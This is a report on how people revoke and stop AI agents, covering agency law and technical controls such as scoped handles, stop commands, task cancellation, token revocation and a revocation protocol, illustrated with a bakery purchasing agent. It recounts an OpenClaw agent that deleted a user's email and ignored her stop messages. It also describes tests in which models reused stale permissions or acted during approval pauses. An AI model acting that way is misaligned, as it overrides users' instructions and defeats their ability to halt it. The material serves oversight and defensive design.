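In one example, the agent has to carry a timeout setting from one program file into another. It starts with permission to change only the first file and run that file's tests. It can request access to the second, and PORTICO grants the request because a written contract for the task allows it. PORTICO then gives the agent a "handle", a reference that works only for that file and that grant. When the tests pass, PORTICO cancels the handle. Even if the agent still has the file's name, the old handle no longer works. The agent cannot extend or close a grant by saying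 it has finished, because PORTICO accepts only events from a source it trusts, such as a test PORTICO ran itself.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never revoked them. In one test, both completed all ten tasks. When the agent later tried to reread a file, PORTICO blocked every attempt and the other version allowed every one. In six further cases, a live model was instructed to reuse an old permission, for example to change a file or contact an outside server. The version without revocation carried out all six actions, and PORTICO carried out none.

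These results show that the mechanism works as designed, but a system that never removes permissions was bound to fail such a test. The drop in completed runs is more informative. On a set of tasks that often needed extra access, PORTICO completed 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 for a fixed list of permitted tools. In another comparison, it completed 31 of 42 runs, while the version that never revoked permissions completed all 42. Some permissions ended too early, and sometimes the model did not request a new one. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long the contracts take to write, which may be the largest burden for a small business.

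Keeping flour in stock is an ongoing task, but each purchase has an end. The bakery's payment system could grant permission to buy when the recorded stock falls below ten sacks and withdraw it when a supplier confirms an order. AgentBound's per-run permissions expire after a set time, and a new run can obtain another. Withdrawing permission on the supplier's confirmation would stop the agent from ordering the same flour again half an hour later, provided the system did not restore it until the delivery arrived. It would not help if the bakery had burned down, because the contract does not cover that event.

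### A check at the start of each run

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends confirming authority at every privileged action, especially after a delay or a change of context. An always-running agent has a delay before every run, so the start of the run is a natural place for a first check. For the bakery, the check could consist of three questions:

1. Is the aim still live? The grant should list the facts that the aim depends on, such as that each shop is open. The software can test this against the till, and treat three trading days without a sale as a sign that the shop may have closed.
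2. Have the key facts moved past a stated bound? The owner might choose a price more than 25% above the average of the last three orders, or weekly flour use that has fallen by half.
3. Has the owner been heard from? Any action under the owner's own login in the last seven days would count, such as changing a price or answering a message.

Ordinary code can check all three, so a model working from an old memory cannot bypass them. The model can add a warning if it reads something worrying in the inbox, but it should not be able to overrule a failed check. If the till is offline and the software cannot complete the check, the agent should not buy. In every case, the agent can still read messages and write to the owner.

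The second question should also cover changes to the agent itself. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) considers when an earlier grant of authority should remain valid after the agent gets a new model, a new tool or a changed memory. An owner who subscribes to a product presumably accepts routine updates. But if an update lets the agent apply for trade credit, the agent should not do so until the owner agrees, because the owner never considered giving it that power.

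Engineers have proposed a stricter version of the third question. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, describes credentials that expire within a fixed period once the party that granted them stops sending a signal. The inventors call this signal a heartbeat, although it does the opposite of OpenClaw's old heartbeat, which started the agent. For the bakery, the owner would have to send the signal personally, because a server can keep sending it for months while the owner is in hospital.

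A recent login shows that the owner could have objected, but not that they have thought about flour, so it cannot replace the expiry date that forces a proper review.

### Keeping the questions few

An owner who had to answer the check at every run would soon switch it off, as people often do when they get too many requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that human review played a part in 105 of 290 incident reports, and in 80 of those the user had allowed the agent to proceed without asking. Surapani and colleagues describe a trade-off in which frequent requests lead people to grant broad, lasting approval, while infrequent requests let outdated authority continue.

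Asking less often does not guarantee better answers, however. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved each action separately. Others set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action. The second group saw about 11 requests instead of 18, but the share of improper actions it blocked was 20 percentage points lower. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the improper actions when asked. The study shows that people can approve improper actions even when they are fresh. It does not show that fatigue is harmless, because 18 requests are probably too few to produce the weariness that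 builds up over months.

After the start-of-run check, the agent should therefore question its owner only if something has failed and it would otherwise place an order. At the bakery that might mean one or two questions a month. Each should describe what has changed, for example "White flour is now $50 a sack, up from $25. Buy ten sacks for this week?" If the question were only "Approve order?", the owner could easily say yes without thinking. An agent that sends emails all day would need looser bounds, and its owner would have to accept that some stale authority will go unnoticed.

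### Three events at the bakery

In the first event, the price of white flour doubles from $25 to $50 a sack. The bakery's usual order of 40 sacks now costs $2,000, which is exactly the limit, so the written grant does not prevent it. The owner still needs flour, and the authority to buy it has not ended altogether. But before spending twice as much, a competent buyer would want to know whether the owner meant to raise prices, bake less or look for another supplier. If only one supplier has doubled its price, the buyer would use another. If all three have and the storeroom holds two weeks' flour, the buyer would ask the owner. With one day's flour left and no reply, the buyer could reasonably order enough to keep the shop open and leave the larger decision to the owner. The 25% bound would make the agent stop and ask in any case. An owner who wants it to make the small emergency purchase should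 write that into the grant.

Suppose the bakery has a second shop, and the owner closes it. The staff and the landlord know, but nobody tells the agent. When the last sacks leave the closed shop, its stock record falls to zero, and the agent treats this as an urgent shortage. If the inbox contains an email about the closure, the agent's authority to supply that shop has ended, even if the model failed to make the connection, because a reasonable buyer who had read the email would know that the owner no longer wanted flour there. Its authority to supply the other shop continues. If nothing the agent could consult mentioned the closure, its authority continues for both shops, and the owner must pay for flour that nobody will use. The check on the till would catch the mistake after three trading days without a sale, but before then only someone who remembered the agent could prevent it.

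In the third event, the owner, who runs the bakery as an individual, falls into a coma, and the doctors do not yet know whether the owner will recover. Under section 3.08, the buyer's authority continues because nobody has notice that the loss of capacity is permanent and no court has ruled on it. This suits a bakery whose staff are still baking. But if only the owner can bake and the shop has shut, a buyer who knew that would conclude that the owner did not want more flour. The buyer's authority would then end under section 3.09 because of the closed shop rather than the coma.

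The software may have no information about any of this. Without a check, it can spend up to $6,000 a month for as long as the owner is unconscious. The third question in the check would pause purchases after seven days' silence, but if that week ran across the end of a month, the agent could already have spent $12,000. Pausing could also leave working bakers without flour. To avoid both problems, the owner can name a deputy in the grant, whom the agent contacts after two days' silence, and sign a durable power of attorney that gives the same person legal authority over the business.

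If the doctors later conclude that the owner will not recover, the buyer's authority under the original grant ends when the buyer has notice of that. It is harder to say what would count as notice for the AI agent, and a supplier who had heard nothing might still have a claim for flour it delivered.

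## Revoking authority in law: who may do it and when it takes effect

Under section 3.10 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, a principal can revoke an agent's actual authority at any time by a manifestation to the agent, even if the two had agreed otherwise. The revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it.

A principal can revoke authority without using special words. A bakery owner who tells a human buyer "I'll order the flour myself from now on" has revoked the buyer's authority to order flour. Taking back the buyer's company card may also revoke it. An owner who tells only the head baker has not revoked it, because the owner must express the revocation to the buyer. If the baker then tells the buyer, the authority would probably end under the changed-circumstances rule of section 3.09 instead.

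### The power to revoke and the right to revoke

To reconcile Section 3.10 with the ordinary rule that people must keep their contracts, lawyers distinguish the power to revoke an agent's authority from the right to revoke it. A principal who has the power but not the right can still end the agent's authority, but breaks a promise by doing so and may have to pay compensation.

In March 1990, the owner of a struggling resort in the US Virgin Islands hired Hyatt to manage it for 30 years. The owner could end the agreement early for few reasons other than poor performance. Hyatt accepted what it regarded as a low basic fee, 1.5% of gross revenue, in the hope of a larger share of later profits. The owner then defaulted on its loans, and in March 1995 a partnership called 35 Acres Associates bought the hotel at a court-ordered sale. The next day, the partnership's lawyer wrote to Hyatt that the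 new owner considered the agreement "void, terminated and/or expired", but Hyatt refused to leave.

In *Government Guarantee Fund of the Republic of Finland v. Hyatt Corporation* (1996), the Third Circuit ruled that Hyatt had to leave the hotel because the owner's letter had revoked its authority. Hyatt argued that the letter only reported a termination that had supposedly happened already. The court held that the letter was enough because it showed that the owner no longer assented. The agreement's 30-year term did not prevent revocation. Under the 1958 Restatement, which governed the case, a promise not to revoke is "effective only to create liability for its wrongful termination". Hyatt could therefore still pursue damages, but the court did not decide whether it was owed any.

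The trial judge had explained why courts do not force an owner to keep a manager. A court would have to supervise the quality of the manager's work and hold together two parties who no longer trusted each other. Forcing people to work may also violate the constitutional ban on involuntary servitude. Some of these reasons, such as the servitude ban, do not apply when the agent is software. But the agent still spends the principal's money and makes contracts in the principal's name, which is reason enough to let the principal stop it.

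A bakery owner who has bought a year's subscription to an AI purchasing service can therefore stop the agent in the second month. The developer may be entitled to the other ten months' fees, but it has no right to keep ordering flour. Similarly, a clause in the subscription that requires 30 days' notice could affect what the owner owes the developer, but it would not authorise the agent to buy flour during those 30 days.

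### When a lender holds the power

The main exception to section 3.10 is a "power given as security". Unlike ordinary authority, which exists for the principal's benefit, this power exists for the benefit of its holder or a third person, to protect a property right or ensure that someone performs a duty. The Third Circuit quotes a standard example in which a borrower who needs more time to pay authorises the lender to collect money that somebody else owes the borrower and put it towards the debt. The lender granted the extra time in exchange for this power, so the borrower cannot simply revoke the power.

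Hyatt claimed to hold such a power because it had contributed its brand, its methods and part of its usual fee. The court disagreed because the holder needs an interest in the property itself, separate from what it will earn by managing it. The court also relied on a California case in which a Marriott company managed a hotel business and an affiliate had invested millions of dollars in it. The owners could dismiss the manager because it was a separate company with no stake of its own.

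Suppose the bakery borrows $30,000 for new ovens, and the loan agreement lets the lender take 10% of each day's card sales from the bakery's account until the debt is repaid. The lender uses an AI agent to calculate the amount and transfer it at midnight. If the owner messages the agent to stop taking money, the message does not end the lender's power to take it, unless the agreement provides otherwise. Software cannot hold a legal power, but the lender holds this one and uses the agent only as a tool. The owner's death or loss of capacity would not end the power either. Full repayment would end it, so a transfer the following night would be improper even if the owner had never complained. Banking rules may let the owner block the payments, but the bakery would still owe the debt.

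If the same agent also orders the bakery's flour, the owner can normally revoke that part of its authority at any time, because the orders benefit the bakery and do not secure the loan. A developer's commission on each order is not security either, because it is only pay for the agent's work. Describing the agent's authority as "coupled with an interest", an older name for these powers, would not change this. The trial judge in the Hyatt case observed that hotel management contracts do not create such an interest even when the parties write that they do.

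### Instructions to ignore later instructions

DeMott's 2014 essay uses a story from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show why people cannot use agency to bind themselves against a change of mind. A young Russian nobleman expects to inherit vast estates and, as a socialist, plans to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise that she will refuse if he ever asks for it, and to regard the older man who asks as somebody else. In middle age, he asks her to consent to revoking the document.

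Parfit's puzzle is whether a man can, when older, release his wife from a promise she made to him when he was young. Agency law avoids the puzzle by treating the younger and older man as a single principal. If the wife were only his agent, she would have to follow his latest instruction, and he could withdraw his earlier order to ignore it. To bind himself, the young man needs an arrangement that gives someone else rights of their own, such as a trust for the peasants or, in Parfit's story, the wife's veto.

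An agent who could choose between a principal's earlier and later wishes would control the principal. If the agent were software, that choice would rest on a model's guess about which wishes to trust. This objection holds even though the earlier wishes are sometimes wiser, as when a recovering gambler asks a friend to hold the bank card. A durable power of attorney helps a principal who can no longer decide, not one who has changed their mind.

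Suppose the bakery owner panics whenever flour prices rise, and so writes in the grant, "Never spend more than $6,000 a month, even if I tell you to." In October, the owner asks the agent to spend $8,000. The earlier limit cannot bind the owner, but it is good evidence that a hasty message may not express a settled wish. A reasonable agent could ask the owner to confirm the next morning. If the owner confirms, the agent has authority to spend the extra money.

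The opposite instruction, "Keep buying even if I tell you to stop", is much more dangerous. Once the agent has notice of a later order to stop, every purchase lacks actual authority, but the owner might still have to pay suppliers who didn't know about the order. Deployers can sensibly delay requests for more power, but they should not delay the order to stop. An owner who needs firmer protection against panic buying could ask the bank for a card limit that only two people together can raise.

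### When software has notice

The time of notice is usually easy to establish for a human buyer, who answers the phone or opens the letter. It can be harder to establish for an AI agent, because a message passes through several computers and the agent may be idle when it arrives.

Suppose the bakery's owner, on a night train, writes "Stop buying flour" and presses send at 1:50 a.m. The phone has no signal, so the developer's service does not receive the message until 2:10. At 2:00, the agent orders $1,900 of flour. The 2:30 run starts from saved instructions without loading new messages and orders $1,900 more from the second supplier. The 3:00 run loads the owner's message and buys nothing. The 3:30 run starts without any history and orders another $1,900 from the third supplier. At 9:00, all three suppliers act on a separate email from the owner and block the bakery's account.

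| Event that gives the agent notice | Orders placed with actual authority | Cost of those orders |
|---|---|---|
| The owner sends the message (1:50) | None | $0 |
| The developer's service receives it (2:10) | 2:00 | $1,900 |
| The agent reads it (3:00) | 2:00 and 2:30 | $3,800 |
| The suppliers refuse further orders (9:00) | 2:00, 2:30 and 3:30 | $5,700 |

The owner owes the price of any order the agent places with actual authority. If the order was unauthorised, the supplier needs another basis for its claim, such as apparent authority, which can continue after revocation, or the contract rules that attribute a program's orders to its user.

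The notice rule mainly protects the agent. Without it, a human buyer who ordered flour before hearing of the revocation would have broken a duty to the owner, and might have to compensate the supplier for claiming authority that no longer existed. Software does not need that protection, but two other reasons for the rule still apply. First, actual authority depends on what a reasonable agent would believe, and no agent can take account of a message that has not arrived. Second, the principal chooses how and when to send the message, so the principal should bear the risk that it does not arrive.

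Both reasons count against making a revocation take effect when it is sent. That rule would shift the risk of delay from the owner to the suppliers, who could not have known about a message stuck in a phone. It would also give an owner who regretted an order a motive to claim that an earlier message had got lost. Minnesota Statutes' *Knowledge and Notice*, a provision of the state's partnership law, distinguishes sending from receiving. One person can notify another by taking reasonable steps to inform them, even if that person never finds out. But that person receives the notification only when it comes to their attention or arrives at their place of business or another place they have "held out" for communications.

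If an agent's authority lasted until outside systems refused its acts, the owner would bear the whole risk. An owner who had clearly told the agent to stop would still be bound until suppliers updated their records. Outside systems can restrain software well, as Desai and Riedl argue, but a refusal shows only that the agent no longer has access. A refusal can still give the agent notice in some cases. For example, a buying agent whose card and trade accounts all stop working on the same morning should ask the owner why before trying another way to pay.

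Ending authority when the agent reads the message looks closest to the human case, and the log of a run can show exactly when the program supplied the message to the model. But the owner bears the risk until then, and the developer controls how long that takes. A product that checked for messages once a day would keep its authority for up to a day after the owner sent the withdrawal, whereas a human buyer could not extend their authority by leaving the owner's letters unopened. It is also unclear whether a message has been "read" if the model receives it and disregards it, or if the next run never sees it. The 3:30 order should count as unauthorised because the owner should not have to give the same notice to every run.

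Treating a stop message as received when it reaches the developer's service best fits the reasons for the rule, provided that the service offers the channel for giving the agent instructions. The owner bears the risk that a bad phone signal delays the message. Once it arrives, the owner has nothing more to do, and the risk falls on the suppliers and possibly the developer, which could have made the software check for a stop before each order. This also fits the discussion of reasonable belief, where the imagined buyer has the information that the software could readily have looked up. At 2:30, the stop message had been waiting for 20 minutes, so that buyer would have known about it. A message to the developer's sales department would not count, because nobody invited customers to control their agents that way.

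Notice to the developer's service arguably should not take effect immediately, because the service is not the agent and even a human buyer needs time to open the post. The Uniform Commercial Code, the model for American state laws on commercial transactions, has a rule for a similar problem in organisations. A notice takes effect when it reaches the person handling the transaction, or when it would have reached that person if the organisation had exercised due diligence. Applied to an AI agent, this rule would allow a short delay for processing, but it would not excuse a 20-minute delay in software that can check a message in seconds.

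Owners who run the software themselves have no developer's service to notify. If an owner uses a messaging app to send a stop message to OpenClaw on a computer in the bakery, notice most naturally takes effect when the message reaches the program there. If the computer's internet connection is down but the agent can still send orders over a mobile link, the owner bears the risk that the message arrives late. This is fair because the owner chose the equipment and can arrange a second way to stop the agent.

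A bill in Congress would make revocation faster without settling these questions. The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June 2026, covers AI agents that act for users on online platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers. The bakery's flour suppliers would be far too small for the bill to cover. The draft would require rules that give users an easy way to revoke an agent's authority and promptly tell the platform, which could then refuse the agent access. It also calls for technical standards for "real-time communication and effectuation of revocation". Senator Mark Warner introduced the bill in July. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the bill does not settle when an AI agent can bind its user or who bears the loss when an agent acts without authority.

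### Who may revoke

If the bakery is a company, a person has to revoke the agent's authority on its behalf, but it need not be the person who set up the agent. A purchasing manager would normally have authority to stop the flour orders, and so would a baker named in the grant as able to pause them. Under section 8.09 of the Restatement, an agent must obey lawful instructions from the principal and from people the principal has designated. The company's grant remains in force after the employee who wrote it leaves, so someone else has to remember to revoke it.

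A trainee with no such role cannot revoke the agent's authority. But if the trainee writes "Stop the flour, the ovens are broken", the news about the ovens may end that authority under section 3.09. The agent should at least pause and ask the owner.

Shared accounts make it harder to tell who gave a command. If four bakery employees use the owner's login, the system will accept a stop command from any of them, but a working password does not prove that the person using it may revoke the agent's authority. Even so, the developer should not have to investigate the bakery's staffing before obeying a command to stop. Restarting the agent is riskier, so the software should require the personal login of someone who may grant authority. Otherwise, an employee who wanted more flour could restart the agent after the owner had revoked its authority.

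Section 3.16 allows two or more people to appoint the same agent as "coprincipals", but it does not cover what happens when only one of them withdraws the agent's authority. Suppose two bakeries use one AI agent and a joint account to buy flour by the pallet, and one owner tells it to stop. The agent can no longer reasonably believe that both owners want a joint order, so it has no authority to place one. It may still buy a smaller amount for the other owner if the grant allows separate orders, but not with the first owner's money. If both owners are partners in a single bakery, the partnership is the principal, and their partnership agreement should state whether either partner can stop the agent alone. Without such a term, the safest design lets either partner pause purchases and requires both to agree before purchases resume.

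A developer can switch off its product, and a supplier can close its website to the agent, but neither can revoke the authority that the bakery granted. If the developer suspends the service for a week and then restores it, the agent may start again with its old authority, even if the owner thought that authority had ended. The owner can end the influence of the developer, one of the "shadow principals" that Lee describes, only by giving up the product.

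### Sub-agents

An AI agent can start other AI agents to do part of its work, and engineers often call these sub-agents. The bakery's agent might start one to compare prices and another to place the order. The legal term "subagent" is narrower. Under section 3.15, a subagent is a person whom a legal agent, with authority to do so, appoints to do some of the agent's work for the principal. The appointing agent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does.

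If the bakery employed a human buyer, and the buyer properly appointed an assistant as a subagent, the assistant would be an agent of both the bakery and the buyer. The owner could therefore revoke the assistant's authority directly. Telling only the buyer would be risky, because the assistant could still reasonably believe that the owner wanted the flour. The general rule in the American Law Institute's section 5.03 attributes an agent's knowledge to the principal, but not a principal's knowledge to the agent, so the buyer's knowledge would not count as the assistant's.

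An AI agent's helpers do not fit section 3.15, because they are not persons and the agent that started them cannot be held responsible to the owner for their mistakes. On the tool view, they are more of the owner's software. The owner's notice to the main agent should then count as notice to all of them, because the helpers have no good faith to protect and the owner may not even know that they exist. If the owner's stop reaches the service at 2:10, a helper that places an order at 2:11 acts without actual authority, even if the main agent never passed the message on. The helpers may still be running, and finding and stopping them is a technical problem.

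According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *By Operation of Law* (2016), an agent's death also ends the authority of any subagents the agent appointed, unless the principal has expressly agreed that they should continue. The comparable case in software is a main program that crashes while its helper programs keep running. Unless the grant of authority allows the helpers to continue, they should not make any new purchases until the owner or a restarted main program confirms what they are to do.

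The position changes when another company runs the helper. Suppose the bakery's agent engages a delivery firm's AI agent to find and book a van. The firm is a legal person and may have become a subagent if it agreed to act for the bakery, although section 3.15 requires a responsible agent and the software that engaged the firm could not be one. The firm may instead be an ordinary contractor. Either way, it cannot see the messages the owner sends to the bakery's agent, so the owner should tell the firm separately about the revocation. Revocation will not cancel a binding contract that the firm has already made for the van.

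The draft *AI AGENT Act* would give the owner more control by barring an AI agent from transferring its authority to another entity's system without the user's "express, specific, and revocable" authorisation. The outside system would also owe the user the same duties as the first agent. The draft does not specify whether revoking the first agent's authority automatically revokes the second's, so an owner would be wise to provide for that in the original authorisation.

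## Stopping a running agent in practice

After an owner sends a message ending an agent's authority, the agent keeps running until a program halts it. By then, it may have passed work to other computers that never receive the message. The owner therefore has to stop the agent and also anything it has already started, which is usually harder to stop.

### Summer Yue's inbox

On February 23, 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, posted screenshots of an OpenClaw agent deleting her email (reproduced on Simon Willison's weblog, 2026). She had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explains that a model can take in only so much text,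 so the software compresses the earlier parts of a long session. The compressed version left out the instruction to wait.

The agent therefore never had authority to delete anything, and Yue's only problem was how to stop it. From her phone she wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 p.m., "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands to delete old mail in bulk. Yue ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and later told the agent she had "killed all the processes on the host", according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

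Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman's *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (2026) reports that Yue lost her entire inbox. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) mentions only an attempt to delete them. Yue's own messages describe deletions, so the agent did delete emails.

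OpenClaw has a list of phrases that its ordinary code treats as a command to stop, without involving the model. Version 2026.2.24, numbered for the day after Yue's post, added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list (OpenClaw, 2026). Before then, the program had probably passed both of her messages to the model as ordinary conversation, which may be why they failed.

OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now lists all three of Yue's commands, but each works only when it is the whole message. By default, any other message sent during a run goes to the model as guidance for its next step. The bakery owner's message from the night train, "Stop buying flour", is not on the list, so it can legally end the agent's authority without triggering OpenClaw's stop command.

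### Ending the process

Killing the processes worked for Yue because the agent deleting the mail was running on a single computer that she could reach. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) points out that killing a process proves only that that process has ended. The agent may already have placed jobs, messages or credentials elsewhere.

Restarting the program can also undo a stop. OpenClaw's agents run inside a background program called the Gateway. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*, a restarted Gateway automatically resumes any sub-agents that the shutdown interrupted, unless their work has gone stale, which takes at least two hours. This is helpful after a power cut but dangerous after an emergency stop, because an owner who unplugs the computer at 10:05 and restarts it at 11:00 to read the logs could restart the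 sub-agents too.

Sending "/stop" in the chat is more thorough in this respect. It aborts the session's work, clears its queues, cancels the active sub-agents, and reports how many of them stopped and how many did not. It leaves the Gateway running, and AllThings.How notes that people often confuse it with the separate command that shuts the Gateway down. Programs the agent started in the background may need their own kill command. Scheduled jobs also have their own commands, which OpenClaw's *CLI reference* lists.

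Closing an app may only postpone a task. Willison (2026) notes in another post that when Anthropic introduced scheduled tasks in its Cowork product in February 2026, a task that came due while the app was closed ran as soon as the user reopened it.

### Cancelling a task

An owner cannot kill a process on another company's computer, so they have to send that company's software a request to stop it. Two common standards include such a request: the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI models to outside tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets agents give each other tasks.

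The Model Context Protocol (MCP) handles long jobs through an extension called *Tasks*, which joined the specification's July 2026 version, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Under *Tasks*, a server that receives a cancellation request must acknowledge it but "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The task may still show as "working" afterwards and may end as "completed". The program that requested the cancellation may delete its own record of the task immediately. If it does, the owner may lose the ID needed to check whether the job stopped.

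A2A offers no stronger guarantee. *Airlock* (2026), which compares the stop controls of several agent systems, notes that A2A has no command to cancel everything, so an operator must list the tasks and cancel each one. The server will try to cancel a task, but pub.dev's *cancelTask method*, the documentation for one A2A program, warns that the task may already have finished or may not support cancellation. Google Cloud's reference page for its version tells callers to expect no more updates about a cancelled task, if the agent supports cancellation. But a lack of updates is poor evidence that work has stopped, since the bakery might hear nothing more about a flour order that the supplier was still packing.

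Zhu and Wang defend this caution, because no protocol can guarantee that work can be recalled once it has passed an irreversible point. An owner who sees "cancelled" on a screen may wrongly take it as proof that nothing more will happen.

### Effects that arrive after a cancellation

Cancellation can also fail inside a single program. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six open-source frameworks, which are toolkits for building agents. Five run in Python (LangGraph, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI), and the sixth is LangGraph's JavaScript version. Each test ran a tiny workflow with no AI model and recorded exactly when an action took effect, so any failure came from the framework.

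A program often gives a slow job, such as waiting for a supplier's website, to a separate worker thread. In all five Python frameworks, a tool running on such a thread still took effect after the program had reported the run as cancelled. When Khan ran the same kind of tool without a separate thread in three of them, cancellation worked. In the JavaScript framework, cancellation failed even without a separate thread. A programming choice that the bakery's owner cannot see can therefore determine whether the "cancel" button stops an order.

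Time limits were just as uneven. In three frameworks, the action could take effect after the program had reported a timeout. CrewAI reported the timeout only once the late action had finished. OpenAI's framework did not allow its built-in time limit on a kind of tool that it could not interrupt, which at least avoids implying that the limit would stop the tool.

Khan's main finding is that in all five frameworks that can pause for approval before an action, the pause stopped only the branch of work awaiting approval. Suppose the bakery's agent requests approval for a flour order and, in the same step, tells another supplier to cancel a delivery. The cancellation goes out while the owner is still deciding on the flour. Khan then ran four AI models on tasks likely to produce this pattern, and in 215 of 1,200 runs the agent took another action during the pause. On more natural customer-service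 tasks, the two models tested usually took consequential actions one at a time, so the fault is probably much rarer in everyday use.

Khan also found 13 public reports of related failures, only two of them about cancellation. Cancellation failures may be underreported, because an owner who has pressed "cancel" may never connect a later delivery with the cancelled run.

To fix this, Khan built SoundGate, a separate program that must approve every outside action before it happens. When Khan routed the actions in those 1,200 runs through SoundGate, none slipped past it. Like AgentBound's checks, SoundGate fails if the agent can reach the supplier another way.

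### Revoking a token and waiting for it to expire

An agent usually proves to a website that it has permission by presenting a token. Under OAuth, the most common standard for this, the agent holds an access token for making requests and often a longer-lasting refresh token for getting new access tokens.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) added a way to cancel tokens before they expire. A program notifies the authorization server that issued the token, and the server invalidates it. According to a late draft of the standard, edited by Lodderstedt, the invalidation is immediate, but some servers may receive the update later than others. The authorization server's policy determines whether related tokens also stop working.

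A more serious gap arises from the way the supplier's website checks tokens. *Revoking Access*, a guide for programmers, describes two methods. If the website looks up each token in a database, a revoked token fails at the next request. The other method uses "self-encoded" tokens, which contain the information needed to check them, including when they expire. A website that relies only on this information accepts a revoked token until it expires. Unless the website also receives a list of revoked tokens, the owner can only block renewals and wait.

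The reply to a revocation request is weak evidence too. AuthHero, a login product that follows the standard, sends the same success code whether it has revoked the token, never issued it, or issued it to a different program. This keeps strangers from using the replies to discover which tokens exist, but an owner who submits the wrong token also gets a success code while the token they meant to revoke still works.

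Short-lived tokens limit the damage even if the message revoking them never arrives, because they expire on their own. But the agent must renew them constantly, and it stops working whenever the server that issues them is down. Expiry also blocks only actions that need the token, so a supplier that accepted an order on Monday can still ship it on Tuesday after the token has expired.

### The bakery from 9:50 to 11:00

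Suppose the agent's 9:30 run takes longer than usual because a supplier's website is slow. At 9:50 the agent obtains a 60-minute token for the first supplier, whose website checks self-encoded tokens without contacting any other server. At 9:55 it queues a $2,000 order for the second supplier with an ordering service, which will send the order at 11:00 using its own login.

At 10:05 the owner revokes the agent's authority and its token, and the authorization server stops renewing the token, but nobody switches off the schedule. At 10:30 a new run starts without any history and finds a token with 20 minutes left, so the agent orders $2,000 of flour from the first supplier. The token expires at 10:50, so the 11:00 run can't buy anything, but at 11:00 the queue releases the other order. If each run places at most one order, orders for up to $4,000 of flour have gone out since the owner revoked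 the authority. Whether the bakery must pay for it depends partly on what the suppliers knew.

With five-minute tokens, the agent's last token would have expired by 10:10, and the 10:30 run could not have obtained another. The queued order would still have gone out, because the ordering service does not use the agent's token.

| What the owner does at 10:05 | 10:30 order | 11:00 order | Total sent |
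|---|---|---|---|
| Revokes a 60-minute token | Sent | Sent | $4,000 |
| Revokes access that relies on five-minute tokens | Stopped | Sent | $2,000 |
| Revokes a 60-minute token and switches off the schedule | Stopped | Sent | $2,000 |
| Revokes a 60-minute token and deletes the queued order | Sent | Stopped | $2,000 |
| Gets both suppliers to refuse the agent's orders at once | Stopped | Stopped | $0 |

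Switching off the schedule and deleting the queued order would also bring the total to zero, but only if the owner knows the queue exists. Having the supplier refuse orders stops even those the owner has forgotten or never heard of.

### What a stopped agent leaves behind

Queued orders are one of several things that can outlast the agent:

- A queued order sits on another computer until its time comes. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, warn that delayed operations can outlive the approval behind them. Software may also retry an order when it doesn't know whether the first attempt succeeded, so one order can become two.
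- Scheduled jobs and event triggers remain in place after the current run stops.
- The agent may hold credentials that somebody issued separately, such as a login for another supplier or a card number saved on a website. It may also have used one credential to create another, which can survive when the owner revokes the first.
- Sub-agents may keep working alone. In OpenClaw they carry on after the main agent finishes normally or reaches its time limit, and by default they can start sub-agents of their own, to a depth of five levels.
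- A supplier may have reserved a pallet or a delivery slot for the bakery. Depending on its terms, it could turn the reservation into a sale without asking for permission again.

### Zhu and Wang's protocol

Zhu and Wang's protocol, published in September 2026, aims to establish whether a withdrawn authority can still cause anything new to happen. Each grant has a version number, and every task or credential that relies on the grant has a record of that version. If the bakery's current grant is version 7, revocation works as follows:

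1. A permanent record retires version 7, and nobody can reactivate it. The same entry fixes the list of systems to check and of messages already on their way between them.
2. The systems that issue credentials stop creating, passing on or enlarging any authority under version 7. An agent that already has a credential can still use it at this stage.
3. Every system that can accept an act, such as a supplier's order desk, puts up a barrier. From then on it refuses anything that relies on version 7. It also produces a receipt for each relevant order that it accepted before the barrier went up, including any that arrived after the owner's revocation.
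4. The systems account for work in transit. Each message between them has a unique number and must end in exactly one way: the receiver accepted it, a barrier refused it, or it expired. Without this step, the ordering service could truthfully report an empty outbox and the supplier an empty inbox while an order was travelling between them.
5. A separate program examines the evidence and reports that the old authority has stopped, that it has not stopped, or that the answer is unknown. Missing evidence never counts as success, however long the owner waits.

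In the bakery's case, the queue would still release the order at 11:00, but the second supplier's barrier would refuse it because the order relies on version 7. If that supplier takes orders only by email and has no barrier, the report would correctly be "unknown", because it may be impossible to tell from outside whether the supplier has discarded the order or still intends to fill it.

Zhu and Wang tested the design with 17 cases, and all 17 ended as they had specified in advance. In the most useful cases, a worker program acknowledged a cancellation and then attempted the act anyway. The act went through in both cases that used only cancellation and in the one case where the system had retired the authority but put up no barrier. With a barrier, the system refused the act in both cases. It also refused the act after a restart, and when a program that had started before the revocation tried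 to act on old information. This is convincing evidence that the barrier made the difference, because the worker behaved the same way each time.

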